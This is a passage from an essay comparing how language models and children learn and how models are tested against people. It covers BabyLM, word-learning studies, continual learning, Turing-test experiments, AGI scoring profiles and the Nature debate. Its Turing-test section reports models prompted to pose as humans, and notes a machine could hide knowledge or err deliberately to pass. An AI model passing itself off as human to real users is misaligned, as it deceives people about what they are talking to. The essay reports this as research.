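$$\text{model: } 3\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 0.9\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

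$$\text{child of four: } 16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres} \times 1\ \text{byte/s} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

The multiplication is right, and 16,000 hours is plausible, at 11 waking hours a day. The figure of one byte per second for each optic nerve fibre is doubtful. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an older version in which LeCun used ten bytes per second and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest models. In the newer version, the child has seen only 28% more. Other estimates put the optic nerves' total at 1 to 10 million bits per second, which would give the child 7 to 72 trillion bytes, less than the model's 90 trillion.

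A four-year-old may well have seen about as much data as a language model, but the claim that the child has seen more could easily be wrong. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because an hour of looking at the ceiling counts as many bytes as an hour at a market. LeCun thinks the repetition in video is useful, since a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find.

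Blind children are a harder problem for this reply, because they receive almost none of these bytes and still learn to talk and reason. A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images on which leading models train. The volume of visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words, though sight surely teaches them a great deal.

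### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a competition begun in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the main English track, or 10 million in the small one. The model may go through this text about ten times. The organisers supply a collection that includes 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 22 million of film subtitles, but entrants can use other text.

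Models learn a lot of grammar under these rules. One test, BLiMP, uses pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

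Overall progress has been slow. In 2025 no competition entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, the highest public score on 8 September 2026 was 42.25, from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, who say that an AI system did the research from start to finish. The best score from anyone else was 41.80. (The workshop itself meets at the end of October.) These totals average nine very different measures, so the separate results for the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare are more informative:

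| Test | Example of what it takes | Range of scores (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Preferring "the keys are" to "the keys is" | 67–73 | 50 |
| Entity tracking | Knowing where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box | 17–29 | 20 |
| GlobalPIQA | Judging how to do everyday physical things | 36–41 | 37.5 |

These models have learned a fair amount of grammar and almost no physical common sense. Unlike large models, they can't pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They also report that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

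A child who has heard as many words can do all of this, so she must be learning much of it from something besides the words. The BabyLM models show that a model can be much better at grammar than at other things. They don't refute step 4, though, because they don't write well enough to count as fluent.

Adding pictures or a teacher hasn't helped so far. No entry that used images beat the organisers' own models, and none that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the best text-only entries, so Gul and colleagues dropped both as separate tracks. This is weak evidence against the value of sight and conversation, because only one entry used images in 2025 and captioned photographs are very unlike what a toddler sees while she plays.

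### Recordings from a child's head

Video from head-mounted cameras is closer to a child's real experience. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of it from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life. They trained a network to match what he saw with what people around him were saying. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so a general learning method can connect some nouns to things from a small sample of one child's life. However, the test covered only 22 nouns, and matching words to pictures is a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

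*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on only the words from such recordings, made with children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. Results varied a good deal from child to child. The words the models predicted best tended to be the ones children learned, which suggests that some features of speech to children help both models and children learn.

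Nobody can yet train a model on everything one child sees and hears, because the recordings are still too small. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pooled several children's recordings and got 4.67 million words, perhaps a year of listening for one child. It had only 100,000 words for each child.

Children also get better at learning words, and models don't seem to. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, treats each word as a bucket and each time a child hears it as a drop. In his model,

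$$\text{odds that a child says a word at age } t \;\propto\; t^{\kappa}$$

Every drop is the same size if κ is 1, and later drops are bigger if κ is larger. If a child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying a word at 12 months, her chance at 24 months is about 2 in 1,000 with κ at 1 and about two in three with κ at 11. Frank fitted the model to vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese and found κ values between 10.6 and 13.3. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

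Some of this acceleration may come from maturing memory and hearing, or from children getting better at pronouncing words they already know, since the reports count words that children say. But some probably comes from children using what they know to learn more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A large model can also use a new word right after someone explains it in a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights, and Frank's result concerns what a model learns through changes to its weights.

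### What children do besides listen

Children experiment with things to find out how they work. Psychologists have given preschoolers a box that lights up when certain blocks are on it, and the children tried different combinations until they knew which blocks light it. Someone who only watches can't always tell whether a block caused the light or just happened to be there. Pretraining data includes other people's reports of such experiments, but a model can't run its own during pretraining.

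The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks of language models as a way of passing on culture, like writing or libraries. Henry Farrell, who has written with her, explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* that on this view children discover new causes, while models mostly transmit what people have already discovered. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits less well once developers let a model run programs and learn from the results.

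Children also choose what to learn. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-old babies look away from events that are too predictable or too surprising, and keep watching the ones in between. In pretraining, developers choose the text, and the model is trained on all of it, including any text it has nothing left to learn from. One of the 2025 BabyLM winners departed slightly from this by concentrating training on the words the model was worst at predicting.

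Children also take part in conversations. If a toddler points at a horse and says "doggy", her father can correct her while she is still looking at it. Caroline Rowland and colleagues attribute much of children's speed to social and sensory cues like these, according to Technology Networks' *Toddlers still learn language faster than AI*. During pretraining, a model processes millions of other people's conversations but doesn't take part in any. Human ratings in post-training do supply some feedback, and Frank suggests that this is why ChatGPT answers so appropriately.

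### Why a model stops learning

A child who learns something on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. A language model can lose everything it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, because its weights usually stay fixed after release. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, adds that a model's knowledge of the world stops at the date its training text ends.

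There are practical reasons for this. Millions of people use the same model, and if it learned from all of them, one person's secrets or lies could turn up in another's answers. Developers also test a model before they release it, and those tests would be a less reliable guide to its behavior if it kept changing afterward.

The main technical reason is forgetting. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so adjusting them for a new task can make the model worse at an old one. Yang and colleagues saw a subtle form of this in small models. After further training, a model could recover its performance on familiar examples but still fail to apply the same skill to new names.

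Memory tools get round the problem without changing the weights. The software saves notes about earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. This works well for a fact, such as a user's nut allergy, or for a procedure that someone can write down. It works less well for the kind of skill that a nurse builds up over a year on a ward, most of which she couldn't put into notes. (Long-term memory is also among the weakest areas for models in tests of general ability.)

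Research on continual learning tries to let the weights change safely. One method mixes old training text with the new. Another, from James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks:

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here *L*ₙₑw is the loss on the new task, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight *i*. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages, its scores on the earlier ones fell.

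Keeping a model's weights fixed is partly a choice. The company Cursor said in 2025 that it retrained the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, using programmers' reactions. This is still very different from an assistant learning one person's job over months, as a new employee does.

### A cipher that exposes the training

If training shapes what a model can do, its mistakes should reflect that training. Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

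One test used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "the glass broke" becomes "gur tynff oebxr". Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did far better with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts that are no harder.

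This happens to people too. Readers often miss a repeated "the" because they see what they expect. But someone who decodes a message letter by letter, with the alphabet in front of her, would not do four times better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones. GPT-4's performance therefore differed from a person's in a way the researchers had predicted from its training.

Reasoning models do better on this test, but they still make more mistakes when the answer is unlikely. McCoy and colleagues (2024) repeated it with an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought. It got 92% of likely messages right and 47% of unlikely ones, and it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. Its score on unlikely messages was higher than GPT-4's, and almost as high as GPT-4's score on likely ones. Newer models have had much more of this training and would probably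 do better still. A model that can run code could also decode the message with a short program, and then the likelihood of the answer would make no difference.

### Beyond imitation

The training that improved o1 doesn't ask a model to imitate anyone. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The software then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

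$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

DeepSeek used this method in 2025 on a base model, without giving it any human examples of reasoning. The model's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Unlike text prediction, this training penalises a mistake even when many people make it. In principle, the model can also find methods that nobody has written down.

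Researchers disagree about how much new ability the later training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models could often solve the same problems given enough attempts. If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On this account, the later training mostly makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Other researchers report that longer training produces solutions that the base model never finds.

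Either way, the newcomer could be right that a fluent model has some human ability but wrong that fluency is the reason. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts isn't reliable enough to count as having the ability. Learning language gave the model the component skills, which supports step 4, but it took practice on mathematics to make the model reliable.

Models now also learn by acting, seeing what happens and improving, as children do. This weakens the objection from training, because models may learn from practice what they could never learn from imitation. The practice is narrow, however. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but it can't easily check whether someone comforted a friend well. This training therefore tends to make models better at the tasks that are easiest to mark, and to make their mix of abilities less like a person's.

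Some researchers doubt that practice on this scale is enough. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the writer recalls needing about 50 supervised hours to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. Her 50 hours is an underestimate because she had also spent her childhood watching roads from the back seat, but counting that time would not close the gap.

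### The linguists' dispute

Linguists disagree about whether we can learn anything about human language from language models. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that we can. Models learn complicated grammar without built-in rules, so researchers can use them to test claims about what a learner needs to start with. Researchers can also control everything a model reads, which they can't do with what a child hears.

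In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model may produce human-like text but does not have human language. They hold that human language is a system for building nested structures of thought, and that strings of words are only its outward form. They add that children need very little input to acquire this system, and at some stages produce structures that the adults around them never use.

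Yes-or-no questions are a standard example. English speakers turn "The boy who is crying is hungry" into "Is the boy who is crying hungry?" by moving the main verb to the front. A simpler rule would move the first "is" in the sentence. Children rarely hear examples that would rule out the simpler rule, yet they don't seem to adopt it. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on speech to children, the networks tended to follow the simpler, wrong rule. This supports Bolhuis and colleagues, at least for those networks and that amount of text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets up a broader test, which removes direct examples of a rule from a child-sized amount of training text and checks whether a model still learns the rule.

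The other main disagreement is about "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than several scrambled versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the clearest difference was for randomly shuffled words, which aren't a language, and that other studies found models learn backwards English about as well as normal English.

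The result for backwards text is unsurprising, because a perfect predictor's total penalty depends only on the probability of the whole passage, which is the same in either direction. So a general learner should find forwards and backwards text about equally hard. If children couldn't learn backwards English, that would be good evidence that they are not general learners of this kind. Nobody can raise a child on backwards English to test this, so the evidence comes from adults, whose language areas respond differently to the rules of real languages and to invented rules that no human language uses.

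Bolhuis and colleagues have a good case that models and children learn differently, and some researchers who train models on child-sized text agree. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* treats GPT-2 only as something worth comparing with a child, not as a model of how a child learns. But even a poor model of how children learn can show that a piece of grammar is learnable from text, which is useful evidence when someone claims it isn't. Popescu-Belis also calls today's models a poor model of human language, but thinks they may still understand it in their own way.

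## Tests that compare models with people

A model and a child may learn very differently and still gain the same abilities. The direct way to find out whether they have is to give models and people the same test.

### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the human. The machine passes if she can't reliably pick out the person. Turing expected interrogators to ask about almost anything. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness answers 105,621 after about thirty seconds. The right answer is 105,721, but the mistake doesn't show that the witness is human, because a machine could make it deliberately to pass as one.

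In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing. The median game had eight messages.

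Some models got only a short prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Students (%) | Online panel (%) | Overall (%) |
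|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators guessing at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. Its low score shows that the interrogators could tell some machines from people, so their failure with GPT-4.5 wasn't just carelessness.

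A perfect imitation would win half its games, because nothing in the conversation would favour either witness. LLaMa-3.1, at 56%, was therefore a closer imitation than GPT-4.5, at 73%. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts on GPT-4.5 would have identified the real person 73% of the time, so there was a detectable difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but the interrogators mostly misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-4.5 fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than many humans did.

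Jones and Bergen's first report, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), covered only five-minute games. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time therefore helped interrogators little against the language models, though Jones and Bergen say that a test of an hour or more might help.

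Another variation uses group conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time and asked everyone, including the models, to identify the humans. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, but the experiment was too small to estimate how often this happens in general.

### What the interrogators tested

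The imitation game measures fluency quite directly, and it is harder than simply writing a text because the reader can reply. Jones and Bergen's result is therefore good evidence that a model can be fluent in conversation, which is the starting point of step 4. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of that step, because the interrogators tested little besides fluency.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the witness's day or job, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. An interrogator can't find out in eight messages whether a witness could learn a trade, and few checked whether it could plan a journey.

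The scores also don't track ability. ELIZA won slightly more games than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o can write a working program or explain a contract and ELIZA can't do either. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI system wouldn't be so rude. The persona prompt added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, since a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They are right about ELIZA-style tricks, which lost. But if interrogators judge by slang and typos, a machine can win by using them more convincingly than real people do. The test can even penalise ability, because interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something, so a model that knows a great deal has to hide it.

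The persona result shows that the models lacked one ability most people have, which is to have some idea of how they come across to others. As Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the models could seem human when someone described how, but they were poor at working it out themselves.

### Ten kinds of ability

A single win rate can't show whether a model has the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Intelligence tests for people score abilities separately, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts them for AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a machine with the breadth of human ability, and the paper defines it as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult.

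"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores correlate in people. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
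| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving algebra and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's grocery list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
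| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

No well-educated adult has a profile like either of these. Someone who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't remember anything from the day before would have a rare neurological disorder.

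Step 4 feels natural because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on almost all others. A vocabulary test is one of the best single predictors of how someone will do on a whole intelligence test, so it is reasonable to expect a person who speaks well to reason well. This correlation need not hold for machines, and in 2023 GPT-4 wrote fluent English but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

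A system with some skill can still score zero, because Hendrycks and colleagues give points for reaching an educated adult's level on groups of tasks. GPT-4's total is also low partly because the version they scored couldn't see or hear. By their weights, 28 of the 100 points depend on sight or sound, so no text-only system could earn them, however well it reasoned.

GPT-5 lost one of its reasoning points on a test of adaptation, the kind of card-sorting task that people with severe aphasia also do badly on. The reason is presumably different, since GPT-5 uses language fluently.

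The score of zero for storage comes from tasks that require a system to learn something, such as a person's name or a new format for a balance sheet, and remember it later. Models with fixed weights have no internal way to do this. Reynolds (2025) says in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many rely on very long inputs or outside storage to "fake persistence".

Reynolds also objects to giving every ability the same weight, because a fast system with no lasting memory can collect nine points for speed as if the gap didn't matter. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise imbalance,

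$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where *x*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* as a fraction of full marks. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½ it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero the result falls to zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of values of *p* gives GPT-5 about 24%.

Neither 57% nor 24% is the true figure, because the importance of each ability depends on the task. A nurse needs long-term memory, but a translator who works on one letter at a time can manage without it. The ten separate scores are more useful than any total, though they also involve judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory is independent of the debate about AI, but the choices about how to adapt and weight the tests are not.

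The profile is also getting old. The project's website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out. The scores for reasoning and vision are probably out of date. The score for storage probably still describes current models best, since developers still usually fix a model's weights at release. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out physical skills on purpose, so even a system with 100 points might be unable to do physical work such as plumbing.

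### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a gap in reasoning can close. It is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by pressing things and seeing what happens. The score depends on how efficiently the system plays compared with people, so a system can make some progress and still score very low.

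People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

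*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports both September figures, which come from the foundation's own tests. During a long game, a model relies on what the surrounding software puts into its input. The lower score, 62.7%, comes from standard software that the foundation uses for every company's models, so the foundation treats it as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score comes from software that uses features OpenAI designed for managing that input. It is useful for judging what the whole system can do, though some of that ability belongs to the software, as it does when a model runs a calculator program.

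The rise in scores between March and September shows that the March score didn't prove language models can't handle new situations. But the result doesn't favour step 4 either. Claude Opus 4.6 was already fluent by any ordinary standard, and it scored half a percent on games that people can solve. The later rise didn't come from a large improvement in fluency, because there was little left to improve. Later training and better surrounding software are more likely causes. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which would make the later scores weaker evidence about situations that are new in other ways.

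### Predicting what people choose

None of these tests shows whether a model gets its answers in the way people do. Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to build a language model that reproduces human behavior in detail. They took a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it further to predict people's choices, using transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice wins.

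They then tested it on participants whose data it hadn't trained on. The measure was the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. Centaur's penalty averaged 0.44 per choice, while models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged 0.56. In probabilities,

$$e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64 \qquad e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57$$

so Centaur typically gave about 64% to the choice a person made, and the psychologists' models about 57%. It also coped with changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story with magic carpets in place of spaceships, or a third slot machine.

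Before this training, the Llama model averaged 0.58, almost as good as the psychologists' models. So a model trained mostly on ordinary text can already predict a good deal about how people behave in experiments, though its training text may have described some of those experiments.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but critics doubt that it is a model of the mind at all. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven, and that it could give reaction times of one millisecond. The human memory limit comes from how human memory works, so a system that had acquired the same mechanism would also have the limit.

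Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to give the same answer every time. Anyone who understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur largely kept predicting the original participants' choices. One explanation is that Centaur gets much of its accuracy from a person's earlier choices, since people tend to repeat themselves. The regression in the early brain studies had a similar flaw, because it relied on which readings were close together.

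These criticisms don't refute Centaur's predictions, so a psychologist could still use it to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, at least if the experiment resembled the ones it trained on. But like the example of the network that predicted orbits without gravity, they undermine the inference that a model that predicts something accurately also reproduces the process behind it.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish thinking like a particular person from copying that person. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and gave models a researcher's earlier work. The models then had to reason about a problem from the researcher's latest topic as that researcher would. Another model, GPT-5-nano, graded how well the result matched the researcher's habits of thought on a scale from 1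 to 5.

Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for sharing the researcher's basic assumptions when it was given no papers, and 3.02 when it was given the researcher's earlier papers. Someone else's papers lowered the score to 2.74, and the researcher's other papers on the new topic raised it to 3.55. So the model could use papers close to the answer, but it picked up little of a way of thinking that would carry over to another subject. But a published introduction is polished and is a poor record of how its author thought, and it isn't clear that a human colleague would do much better.

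### The same verdicts for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared models' and people's judgements and the reasons behind them. They had six language models rate the reliability of news sites and compared the ratings with those of professional rating organisations. In another experiment, models and untrained people followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, gathering material from the site and writing a justification.

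The models' verdicts often agreed with people's, but their criteria differed. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on associations between words and verdicts, and sometimes took the form of a text as a sign of its reliability. According to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, people also tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. (Walter Quattrociocchi is one of the study's authors.)

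The criteria that people and models state are an imperfect guide to how they decide. People often give reasons that played no part in their decision, and a model's justification may have as little to do with the calculation behind its verdict. Two human editors might also list different criteria. The difference in confidence is stronger evidence because it appears in what the models did. It also matters in practice, because if a model agrees with a person about a hundred well-known newspapers but is just as sure about a site that appeared last week, their agreement on the newspapers gives false reassurance about the new site.

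### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the commentary that claims general intelligence for current language models and cites Stephen Hawking against the objection about bodies. (One of the four authors is Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test.)

Their argument starts from how we judge people. Nobody can see another person's intelligence directly, so we infer it from what she does, and we don't require her to be perfect or to master every subject. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with ordinary human cases setting what is sufficient. They then sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes:

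1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test.
2. Gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

They hold that leading models have reached the first two levels and that most people never reach the second. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They add that intelligence needn't work as it does in humans, and some are willing to call the models' intelligence alien.

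This is a fairly careful claim about results, made with the concession that the profile and the process may both differ from a person's. But the standard we use for people is hard to apply to a model. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's general ability because we know what else people with medals can do, such as remember what happened last week. For a model, someone has to test each of those other abilities separately, and the ten-domain profile shows that some of them were missing in 2025. Whether a system with such gaps counts as generally intelligent depends on how much breadth "sufficient" requires, which no experiment can settle.

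Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, and Marcus, who is also an author of the ten-domain definition, published a longer version. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues weakened this to good performance on tests. They object to tests partly because developers train for them. They also mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that supposedly passed a Turing test by fooling inexpert judges. Jones and Bergen's experiment is harder to dismiss this way because it compared models directly with people and included ELIZA to check for gullible judges, but it is still a narrow test.

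Their other argument is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people, and the birds then picked out people in new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people, and they conclude that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into whether a system can make judgements, correct errors or generalise reliably.

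The pigeon example is good, but the conclusion goes too far. Correcting errors and generalising reliably are behaviours, so further tests can check for them. Anyone who doubts that the pigeon understands what a person is can give it a task that requires more than spotting one. Block's lookup table shows that no finite set of good answers proves how a system works, but varied and unfamiliar tests can make some explanations much less likely than others.

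In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) raises the related objection that Chen and colleagues fall into a "functionalist" trap, because developers build language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. This is really an objection to behaviourism, since functionalists also care how a system is organised inside. His point about building to the test is fair, but his own example limits it. He allows that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because the code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of producing a correct itinerary. It is much less true of consoling a lonely person, his main worry, because she may need more than good words.

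### What later results have overtaken

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list what current systems can't do, but parts of this list quickly became outdated. They say language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but by May 2026, in tests by the research organisation METR, one model had completed half of the software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours.

They also discount the first computer proofs of open problems in mathematics, several from a list by Paul Erdős, as isolated cases of rapid search and recombination, but such results are no longer isolated. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many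 include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. Mathematicians can still argue about how many of the results contain a new idea, but much human mathematics also recombines known techniques.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken the claim that models lack flexibility in new situations, but they don't refute it, because those games are one narrow kind of new situation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite *The illusion of readiness in health AI* (2025), which found that models kept answering medical questions correctly after researchers removed information the answers depended on, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. A correct diagnosis therefore doesn't show that a model used the scan it was given. Better scores don't remove this worry, because only tests that alter the questions can show whether newer models still have the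 problem.

Their distinction between behaviour and process applies however well a model scores. It is an objection to inferring a human-like process from human-like results, an inference Chen and colleagues don't make.

### Two black boxes or one

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, to be judged by their outputs. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we can only explain it by intelligence. But people designed language models, and we know that they work by optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do, and that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour can't be fully explained by its known mechanism.

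No machine could meet this standard once its makers understood how it worked, and neither could people, if step 1 is right. If neuroscientists one day explained every word you say by the activity of your neurons, it would be odd to conclude that you had never been intelligent, because they would have found out how your intelligence works.

"It predicts tokens" also describes only the task developers trained the model to do, not the method the model learned. The two networks that predicted orbits had the same task but learned different methods, and researchers had to look inside them to find out which method each one used.

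Vannacci is right that the two cases are not symmetrical, but the reason is that we have far more experience with people, and it has little to do with who designed what. When a stranger takes a driving test, the examiner relies on long experience with other people. She doesn't check whether the stranger will still recognise a red light tomorrow, or when the light is slightly taller than usual, because people who pass the test can do these things. Nobody has comparable experience with a new language model, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that its test scores don't reveal.

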